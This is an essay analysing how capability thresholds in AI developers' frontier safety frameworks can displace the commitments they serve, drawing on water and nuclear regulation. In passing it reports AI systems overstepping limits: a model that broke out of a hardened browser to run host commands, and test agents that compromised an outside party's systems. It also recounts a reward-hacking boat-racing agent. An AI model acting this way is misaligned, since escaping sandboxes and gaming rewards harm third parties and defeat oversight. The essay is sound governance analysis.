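# How interim capability and safety thresholds replace the commitments they serve in AI frameworks, and how to prevent it

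## What thresholds are for, and what it means for one to replace a commitment

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep its most capable models from causing a catastrophe or helping someone cause one. The developer makes a broad promise, called the overarching commitment, which is usually to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It then names capability thresholds, which are things a model might become able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply the protections the framework specifies. Developers use thresholds because nobody can directly measure the risk of catastrophe before releasing a model, but testers can find out, at least roughly, what the model can do.

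A threshold is a means to an end, but people who work with one every day can come to treat it as the end. They then consider a model safe because it is below the threshold, or, if it is above, because staff have put the listed protections in place, whether or not the risk has come down. This is called goal substitution, and regulators in environmental protection, nuclear power, health care and education encountered it long before AI developers did.

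Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework by mid-2026. The index also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

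Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), but California and New York now require them, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include a duty to write and publish a framework. OpenAI (2026) has since written a second document to show how its practices correspond to the new legal requirements, and keeps its older framework as the foundation.

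### From a capability to a safeguard

That older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), shows how the parts fit together. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It promises not to deploy models capable enough to pose such risks until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" them. For each area of concern, its staff write a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen, and derive two thresholds from it. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and it then needs safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented danger, and it then needs safeguards during development as well.

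In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not know about) of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

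Staff run automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes these tests as measuring proxies for the threshold, and sets in advance the score on each that signals a possible crossing. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which can declare that the model has crossed the threshold, declare that it hasn't, or ask experts to study it in more depth. If the model has crossed, staff write a report on how harm could still occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group judges whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

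A model called Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. It attributed the pause to the early evidence on Astra and a recent security incident in which AI agents under test had compromised an outside party's systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Whether these measures amount to the halt in the 2025 text depends on when OpenAI considered its Critical standard specified, and neither this announcement nor the next one gives a date.

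OpenAI made the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model's training data had included the benchmark material, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

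OpenAI then said the safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop suspect activity and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

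A benchmark score is a proxy for an ability, the ability for a danger, and a refusal rate for a reduction in that danger. OpenAI's staff checked the first proxy when they distrusted a perfect score. The last is harder to check, because a refusal rate of 91.5% doesn't measure risk. Someone still has to argue that the remaining 8.5% of requests would not let a determined attacker succeed, given the other safeguards in place.

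Some frameworks set thresholds without saying what the company will do when one is crossed. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Goals, thresholds, targets and standards

The vocabulary for thresholds and commitments is loose, but climate lawyers have helped make it more precise. *Hitting the Target?* (Hilson, 2020) sorts statements about a desired future by how concrete they are. A goal is general and abstract, an objective is a measurable step toward it, and a target is the most specific, nearly always a number and usually with a date.

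The UN climate convention aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The Paris Agreement puts figures on "dangerous": warming should stay well below 2°C, and countries should try to hold it to 1.5°C. Hilson points out that these figures have no date because nobody wants to reach them. They mark a level to stay under, so in the language of AI frameworks they are thresholds. Hilson classifies them as a target, while the treaty calls them a "long-term temperature goal". The label matters little here, but this is a small example of people giving a number the name of the thing it stands for.

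| Term | Meaning | Climate example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overarching commitment | The broad result a policy promises | Preventing dangerous warming | Keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low |
| Threshold | A level at which a duty begins or a limit applies | 1.5°C and 2°C of warming | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Interim target | A result due by a date, on the way to a distant goal | The EU's 2014 target of cutting emissions at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 | Anthropic's goal of outdoing its outside testers by January 2027 |
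| Safeguard standard | The protections due once a model reaches a capability threshold | No close counterpart | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse |

Both Anthropic entries involve automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers. ASL-3 is a package that includes these filters, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties it to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For the interim target, Anthropic undertook in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways past the filters that would match or beat the combined efforts of its outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. This is real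 progress on finding holes in the filters, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of misuse is now acceptable, and someone who reads the word "completed" can easily overlook that question.

### How the means becomes the end

The sociologist Robert Merton described this mechanism in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy and called it the displacement of goals. A large organization needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them for it. Staff then come to treat the rules as absolute rather than as serving a purpose, so that, in a phrase Merton borrowed, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This causes problems in cases the rule's drafters did not foresee. In Merton's example, American officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, because the expedition had interrupted the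 five years' continuous residence the rule required. Nobody in the example acted in bad faith, and the failure came from the same training that makes an office reliable in ordinary cases. Accounting researchers study a related habit in individuals, called surrogation, of treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two conditions in organizations. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries the policy out in full, but the policy does little for its stated purpose. An AI developer in the second condition would run every test on schedule, file every report and install every listed safeguard, with hardly any effect on the chance of a catastrophe. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect, because an auditor who checked the developer's conduct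 against its framework would find nothing wrong. It is probably also the more likely condition as frameworks become legal duties with penalties for ignoring them.

Goodhart's law concerns the measure itself. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on legal rules for new technology, retells a standard example from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting that this would lead it to race well. It learned to drive in tight circles collecting bonuses and never finished the course. The researchers still wanted a boat that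 won races, so a measure can fail even while everyone has the goal in mind. Goal substitution is worse in one respect, because the people who would have noticed that the measure had failed are no longer checking it against the goal.

### What substitution is not

Missing a target is different from substitution, in which a company meets the target without serving its purpose. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed, and said that the delay had made the evaluations better. If that is true, the company served the rule's purpose even though it broke the rule.

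A developer that openly gives up a commitment is also not substituting a threshold for it, because substitution leaves the original promise in the text. Anthropic openly gave up a commitment in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk whatever its competitors did. Critics may think such a step is wrong, but they can see it and argue against it.

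A threshold that has replaced its commitment is hardest to distinguish from one that was a poor proxy from the start. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls a rule misspecified when it fails to achieve its purpose in practice because it relies on a proxy term or metric. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union had a system that sent missiles partway around the earth and brought them down before they completed a circuit. The system was legal because an object is not in orbit until it has gone around once, and it let the Soviet Union strike from space while evading American early-warning radar. The treaty's wording was bad, but the Americans did not mistake compliance with it for security. They extended their warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital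 missiles.

Conversely, a well-chosen threshold can displace its goal if people stop asking what it was for. In practice the two failures reinforce each other, because a developer that has stopped asking will not notice when a threshold that was once a sound proxy no longer is. A good way to check for displacement is to examine a case where the threshold and the commitment conflict. If the people in charge point out the conflict and deal with it, the commitment still guides their decisions.

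### Why use thresholds at all

Despite these hazards, replacing thresholds with a simple promise to keep risk acceptable would be a mistake. An example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes up, explains why. "Speed Limit 55" is a crude stand-in for "drive safely". It is overinclusive, because it forbids some safe driving above 55 miles per hour, and underinclusive, because it permits some dangerous driving below. But it is far easier to follow and to enforce consistently, because drivers can read their speed off a dial and police officers can measure it. Lawmakers accept the errors because a rule that everyone can apply often prevents more harm than a more accurate one that each driver interprets alone.

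*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve existing frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions, assess its planned responses or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54%, three times the median. In its current policy, Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of meeting fixed safety levels, but it acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Frameworks therefore need more precise requirements, but adding them also gives people more requirements to mistake for the goal.

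Substitution can enter at eight points in the life of a framework:

1. **Writing the commitment.** If the promise is too vague to break, the thresholds become the only thing anyone can hold the developer to.
2. **Deriving the threshold.** Drafters pick a level that is easy to test and lose the reasoning that linked it to harm.
3. **Setting interim targets.** A milestone reached on time passes for a reduction in risk.
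4. **Deciding what to require below the threshold.** "No extra safeguards due" turns into "safe".
5. **Judging whether a model has crossed.** Staff accept a test score as the capability itself.
6. **Meeting the required safeguards.** The team completes the list, and nobody asks how much risk is left.
7. **Changing the threshold.** A developer moves the line to suit a model it wants to release and describes the move as learning.
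8. **Checking from outside.** Reviewers confirm that the developer followed its framework, without asking whether following it keeps the risk low.

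## Writing down the commitment so that it still binds

Drafters of a framework usually put the broad promise in the opening paragraph and the thresholds and duties in the pages after it. Unless they connect the duties to the promise, staff can carry out every duty without ever consulting the promise. The US Congress faced this drafting problem in 1972, when it rewrote the federal water pollution law, and lawyers have observed the result for more than fifty years.

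### What became of the Clean Water Act's goals

The Clean Water Act passed the Senate 74 to 0 and the House 366 to 11, and both chambers then overrode President Nixon's veto (Lazarus 2023). Its opening section, now the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of goals and policy*, begins with the objective to "restore and maintain the chemical, physical, and biological integrity of the Nation's waters." The section then lists the goals for achieving that objective. Discharges of pollutants into navigable waters were to end by 1985. As an "interim goal", water was to be clean enough for fish and for swimming by July 1, 1983, wherever attainable.

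Adler (2013), in *The Decline and (Possible) Renewal of Aspiration in the Clean Water Act*, examines what legal support Congress gave each of these statements. The goal of ending discharges received substantial support. Congress required a permit for every "point source" (a pipe, ditch or similar outlet) and set two rounds of treatment standards. By July 1977, factories had to use the best practicable technology, and city sewage plants had to meet a basic standard called secondary treatment. In the second round, regulators had to ban an industry's discharges if that was technically and economically achievable, and sewage plants were to move toward recycling their water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could prosecute violators, and citizens could sue them.

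For the interim goal, states had to adopt water quality standards that would "serve the purposes" of the Act, and permit writers had to set limits strict enough to meet those standards. If a river still fell short, the state had to calculate its total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant the river could receive in a day and still meet the standards, and plan how to get below it.

Congress attached no deadline or permit to the objective itself. It defined pollution broadly enough to cover dams, levees and water withdrawals but provided few tools for dealing with them, and it left farmland runoff largely to the states.

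Within a decade Congress had weakened the requirements meant to achieve the goals but left the goals unchanged. In 1977 it added an easier standard for the most common industrial pollutants, and in 1981 it repealed the second round of requirements for sewage plants. The EPA exempted whole categories of dischargers or gave them looser permits. It hardly changed many of its industry standards for decades. For example, it issued the standards for dairy plants in 1974 and has amended them once, in 1995. It also put off the daily-load program until citizens' lawsuits pushed it to begin. The EPA had banned discharges outright in only a few industries, including one type of mine. In Alaska the agencies got around that ban by treating a mine's waste as "fill", which needs a different permit, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let the mine put untreated waste into a lake.

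The Act still achieved a lot. By 2008 the number of Americans served by advanced sewage treatment had risen from under 8 million to about 113 million. The EPA estimated in 2000 that sewage plants had cut their main pollutants by 45% while taking in 35% more sewage. But in 2011 industry still put nearly 250 million pounds of toxic pollutants into surface waters. In Adler's 2013 figures, 53% of assessed river miles and 66% of assessed lake area counted as impaired in at least one respect, thirty years after the interim goal's deadline. Lazarus calls the Act one of the country's great environmental success stories. That is fair relative to 1972, but much less so relative to the objective in the Act's first sentence.

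Adler offers three explanations and thinks each is partly right. Dischargers had more money and more lawyers than the groups on the other side. Congress may have meant the goals only as a prod. And officials may never have believed the goals were achievable, so they set more "realistic" ones, which became the law's goals in practice. This last explanation is goal substitution, and some evidence from the time supports it. Eight months after the Act passed, the National Water Commission told Congress that a no-discharge goal made no more sense than a no-development goal would for land. It preferred standards based on how people use each body of water, which is close to the interim goal.

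Adler's article is a history of a single statute, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. Adler also isn't a neutral observer, since he ran the clean-water program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for seven years. Some of the retreat was planned. In 1972 Congress ordered a mid-course review of whether ending discharges was worth the cost, and it may well have been right to relax the requirement. But it never revised the stated goal, so the Code still contains the 1985 deadline, with no sign that lawmakers effectively gave up on it for sewage plants in 1981.

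Adler proposes defining the objective more precisely by describing the condition a restored river or wetland should be in, so that officials can recognize it and believe they can reach it. A developer could similarly define "acceptable", either as a yearly probability of catastrophe or as a list of things that no user should be able to do with the model's help.

### A health goal beside each limit

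Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA publishes two numbers for most of the contaminants it regulates. One is an unenforceable health goal, the level at which no known or anticipated harm occurs, with a margin of safety. The other is an enforceable limit, which must be as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For arsenic, the goal is zero and the limit is 10 parts per billion. The EPA must review its standards every six years. Keeping the two numbers separate lets regulators admit that a limit is a compromise without weakening the goal to match what utilities can afford.

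Lead is an exception, because most of it gets into the water from pipes and plumbing after the water leaves the treatment plant. The goal is zero, but in 1991 the EPA set an "action level" of 15 parts per billion instead of a limit. If more than a tenth of the taps a utility samples are above that level, the utility must act, for example by making the water less corrosive. The EPA based the number on what corrosion treatment could achieve, not on what is safe to drink, and a utility can comply no matter how much lead is in up to a tenth of its samples.

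People still took the threshold for a safe level. In July 2015, when official results for Flint, Michigan, were below 15 parts per billion, a spokesman for the state's environmental agency said that anyone worried about lead in the city's water could relax. By October, officials had acknowledged the danger and the city had returned to its old water supply. Utilities were already required to print the goal of zero lead in their annual reports to customers, so publishing the goal beside the threshold did not prevent the mistake. It probably helped the officials' critics, who could cite the government's own goal.

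In October 2024 the EPA issued a rule that lowers the action level for lead to 10 parts per billion, with compliance due from November 2027. The rule also requires most utilities to replace their lead pipes within about ten years, whatever their test results. The replacement requirement is the more important change here, because the duty that does most to bring lead toward zero no longer depends on crossing a threshold. A trade association of water utilities challenged the rule in court, and in August 2025 the EPA said it would defend the rule.

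Among AI frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest to this two-number design. For each capability threshold, a table lists the company's own plan beside what it thinks safety would require of the whole industry. The two sometimes differ widely. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that neither top-tier states nor its own most privileged insiders, up to the chief executive, could use the models for catastrophic harm. Its own plan at that level includes ambitious research projects on security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the difference. But drinking-water law requires the EPA to set its limits as close to the goal as is feasible, and Anthropic's plan is under no comparable requirement to approach its industry-wide recommendations.

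### How the developers word their aims

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the aims of five developers. Text outside quotation marks is paraphrased. All of these documents began as voluntary, so the third column shows how firmly each developer has committed itself.

| Document | Overall aim | How firm | Absolute or marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "effectively identify, assess and manage risks" | In the extreme, no development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | Absolute |
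| Anthropic, July 2026 | For itself, "make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs"; for the industry, "keep catastrophic risks reliably low" | No promise to meet the industry-wide aim alone | Absolute for the industry; for itself, risk weighed against benefit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm" | A condition of deployment | Absolute, with an exception tied to competitors |
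| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Address severe risks from powerful AI capabilities | Some measures are only recommendations to the industry | Mostly absolute |
| Meta, February 2025 | Prevent catastrophic outcomes that its models would "uniquely enable" | Development stops if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Marginal |
| xAI, August 2025 | Reduce the risk that its models help someone cause serious harm | Test scores decide | Absolute |

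OpenAI's entry may become outdated. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework, though OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold when it designated Astra on September 1.

The key words in these aims, such as "sufficiently" and "reliably low", are not quantified, and the developer judges whether it has met the aims. In the Seoul text, the companies agreed to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to keep risks below them, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the text gives no broader standard for judging whether they are low enough. A company that adds nothing to the Seoul text is therefore committed only to staying below thresholds it chose itself. xAI went furthest in treating a threshold as the commitment. Under its August 2025 framework, it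 would accept the risk of misuse if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which, like Astra's refusal rate, is a test score and not a measure of risk.

### Absolute or marginal risk

Suppose a developer has a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and a rival has already released an equally capable one with no safeguards. The absolute risk of the developer's model is the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Its marginal risk is how much releasing it raises the chance of a catastrophe from any source. The marginal risk could be close to zero, because an attacker can already use the rival's model. A developer that has promised to limit absolute risk must therefore hold its model back or add safeguards, while one that has promised to limit marginal risk may be free to release it as it is.

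The main argument for taking other developers into account, made by Anthropic, is that the public is exposed to the combined risk from all of them, so a company that stops alone may do little to reduce it. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. One could also argue that an absolute promise isn't worth much if everyone expects the company to drop it once a competitor pulls ahead.

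But a marginal standard lets each developer justify its own risk by pointing to the risk others have already created. If ten successive releases each raise existing risk by 10%, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), yet every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Marginal risk is also harder to check, since it depends on what rivals' models can do and how well their safeguards work. Finally, a second unsafe model is rarely identical to the first, so an attacker who fails with one may succeed with the other.

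A rival's release can't move a threshold whose baseline has a fixed date. For its lower threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer instead compares its model with whatever is currently on the market, the threshold rises a little after every release, including the developer's own.

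Water regulators take almost the opposite approach to a shared problem. If a river already carries more of a pollutant than its daily load allows, a factory can't use that to excuse its own discharge. In principle its limits get stricter, even if its share of the total is small. This works for pipes because one regulator has authority over all of them, but it works badly for farm runoff, over which federal regulators have little authority. AI developers have no such common regulator, so Anthropic's argument can't be dismissed. But a developer can accept that argument and still state an absolute aim for total risk, then separately report its own marginal contribution against a fixed baseline year. If the framework contains only the marginal aim, total risk can keep rising without anyone breaking a promise.

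### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause states what a rule is for. It usually creates no duty, but it helps people apply the rule's other provisions when their wording is unclear or circumstances have changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* discusses legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A guard can't easily tell from the word "vehicle" whether the rule bans an electric wheelchair, but if the rule also states that its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, the guard can see that the wheelchair is allowed. The article recommends including specific, clear statements of purpose in the text of rules for new technology.

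American courts have not treated such clauses consistently. In the 1970s a federal appeals court called the Clean Water Act's goals the "guiding star" of the legislation. In 1982 another appeals court held that announcing a grand goal does not amount to requiring its full achievement. It noted that Congress had declared the goals "consistent with the provisions of this chapter", and inferred that Congress knew the detailed provisions would fall short of them. In 1987 the Supreme Court warned against assuming that whatever furthers a statute's main objective must be the law. In the Alaskan mine case, the appeals court relied heavily on the Act's purposes to stop the dumping, and the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

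The Supreme Court went further in March 2025, in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA*. The EPA had included a general duty not to contribute to violations of water quality standards in San Francisco's sewage permit. The justices held, five to four, that the EPA can't hold a discharger responsible for the quality of the receiving water in this way and must specify the steps the discharger has to take. This is fairer to dischargers, who now know what they have to do. But a city can take every step in its permit while the water stays dirty, and the regulator is responsible for noticing.

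AI developers have adopted the courts' metaphor of a guiding star, apparently by coincidence. Anthropic calls its industry-wide recommendations a "north star", and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". Both companies openly acknowledge that they are not there yet. The Clean Water Act's goal had a deadline, permits and penalties behind it, but Congress and the EPA still drifted away from it.

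A purpose clause has more force when a working provision refers to it. For example, the Act requires state standards to "serve the purposes" of the law. The EPA read this strictly and let states set aside the fishing and swimming goal only where natural conditions made it close to physically impossible. An AI framework needs such a link even more than a statute does, because the developer interprets its own text and usually no judge can review that interpretation. The framework could say that meeting its thresholds and safeguard standards does not by itself show that the risk is acceptable, and require whoever approves a release to state in writing whether it is and why. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring its published risk reports to give the company's reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

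There is little evidence that purpose clauses change outcomes. Van Putten and Jackson (1986), in *The Dilution of the Clean Water Act*, argued that the zero-discharge goal runs through the Act's working provisions and should guide the EPA. Adler's account, 27 years later, suggests that the goal mostly did not guide the agency. But that is one statute, and nobody seems to have compared similar rules with and without purpose clauses. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* bases its advice on case studies of rules that failed, and at least one of those cases is discouraging. In 1992 Congress passed a law to control the digital copying of music, and a Senate report set out its purpose. The law's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the appeals court followed the definition even though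 it acknowledged that doing so would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

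## Deriving a threshold from the commitment

Turning a promise to keep risk acceptable into a level that testers can measure takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. If the drafters write down only the final level, the people who apply it later can't tell when an assumption has stopped being true. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote down most of its steps, and its August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, follows them over four decades.

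### From a goal in words to a figure for engineers

In 1954 Congress required nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. The regulators relied on cautious engineering rules, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating the risk that remained. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC tried out a set of goals from 1983 and adopted the final version in August 1986.

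The 1986 policy starts with two goals stated in words. Nuclear plants should operate so that "individuals bear no significant additional risk to life and health." The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The NRC then chose 0.1% as its number for "significant". For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The number is a judgment, based on the NRC's view that people living nearby would have no special cause for concern at this level. The NRC added that a somewhat higher risk would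 not necessarily be significant. Industry guidance from 2019, which the NRC endorsed a year later, converts the two objectives into yearly chances of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death.

Engineers rarely calculate these chances for an individual plant. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, notes that doing so takes more work than estimating how often an accident would damage the reactor core or release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC therefore works with two simpler figures. In 1990 it accepted a benchmark for core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, which across 100 reactors would mean about one damaged core a century. In 1997 its staff proposed a figure of 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. The 1986 policy contains neither figure. The 1983 trial version included the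 core damage figure, but the commissioners removed it, and in 2001 they declined to issue a revised policy that included both.

The steps are on record, so anyone can check how they fit together. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the objective for prompt death allows someone nearby at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying from the release (1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million). At a site where slow evacuation raises that chance to 1 in 5, a reactor could meet the release figure and still pose four times the risk that the health objective allows.

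The NRC found a bad threshold with the same kind of check. In 1986 it had also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". In 1990 the commissioners believed this was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. The staff spent several years looking for a definition but concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop looking. By then the commissioners had also approved rules for such lower-level figures, taken from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. Among other things, a figure should be simpler than the level above it and consistent with it, and should not be so strict that it amounts to a new policy.

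### What the working figures leave out

Some of the gaps come from the goals stated in words, which cover only life and health, so none of the later numbers accounts for contaminated land. In 1997 NRC staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major harm to society. In 2000 they recommended against a numerical goal for it because they could not predict it well enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a majority of the advisory committee wanted to explore changes to the regulatory framework, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to update the cost-benefit guidance instead. They made this decision openly and gave reasons, but contamination stayed outside the goals partly because it was hard to calculate.

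The first numbers also differed from the written goals in another way. One of the two goals concerns society as a whole, but neither health objective depends on how many people live near the plant. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limits the risk to an individual. A reactor beside a large city can therefore have the same score as one beside a village, even though an accident near the city would kill far more people.

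The working figures also treat each reactor separately. Someone who lives beside six reactors that all just meet the release figure faces about six times the risk from one, even if the reactors fail independently. Reactors can also fail together, as they did in 2011, when a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the NRC's *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Nuclear Power Plant Site Risks*, a complete assessment requires a study of the whole site that covers every hazard and operating condition. When the paper was written, NRC staff were preparing such a study for one site and expected no results before 2015.

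Yearly averages can also hide short periods of danger. The NRC (1998) gave the example of maintenance done while the coolant level in a pressurized reactor is reduced, when the risk can be much higher. The 1983 version of the goals excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk. AI developers can't copy this exclusion, because deliberate attacks are among the main things their thresholds are supposed to prevent.

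### Working back from a tolerated risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a similar chain for AI. A developer would first set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much its model may raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. It would use this threshold to decide which capabilities are too dangerous without safeguards, then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. They accepted that risk estimates were too unreliable for developers to base release decisions on them directly. They also thought regulators were ultimately better placed than companies to choose the tolerated risk.

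A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people would attempt a certain biological attack, and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding in any year. Without AI, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 1,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the developer will tolerate at most another 1 in 10,000 a year from its model. Let N be the number of attackers, p each attacker's chance without the model, m the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and T the tolerated increase. The added risk is N × p × (m − 1), so the developer needs

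m ≤ 1 + T / (N × p)

With these numbers, m can be at most 2. The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of a would-be attacker's chance of success, and any model that exceeds it requires safeguards. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps this threshold but one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Actual situation (illustrative) | Added yearly risk when the model doubles each chance | Largest multiplier within the tolerance |
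| --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 attackers instead of 1,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Each attacker starts with a 1 in a million chance | 10 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Each attacker starts with a 1 in 100 million chance | 0.1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| The model also attracts 1,000 people who would not otherwise have tried | 3 in 10,000 | 1, meaning no help at all |

With 10,000 attackers, the unchanged threshold permits ten times the tolerated risk. Testers would not notice, because they measure how much the model helps and have no way of counting attackers. A threshold can therefore stop serving its purpose even if the model and the tests stay the same.

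The developer still has to translate the multiplier into something testers can observe. A biological attack has several stages, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. If a model raises the chance of success by 20% at each of six stages, the overall chance roughly triples (1.2 to the sixth power is about 3), although a test of any single stage would show far less than a doubling. But a lot of help with planning makes little difference if most attackers could already plan well enough.

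### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

The usual objection is that nobody knows N or p. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, largely confirm this for biology. They tried to derive thresholds from expected harm, defined as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. For cyberattacks they could draw on breach reports, records of software flaws and simulated networks, so later data can correct a bad estimate. For biology they found that the number of sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, and nobody has observed a success rate for the whole sequence of steps. Experts can offer estimates and ranges, but there is no record of past attacks to test them against. The researchers concluded that they could not yet set a biological threshold this way.

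Their cyber calculation is more informative, though most of its inputs are the authors' own guesses. They estimated that making a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview available through a public interface would add about $68 billion in harm a year, and compared this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. The calculation starts from current cybercrime damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across that whole range, but the estimate for access limited to vetted customers depends too much on the guesses to show whether it would exceed $1 billion.

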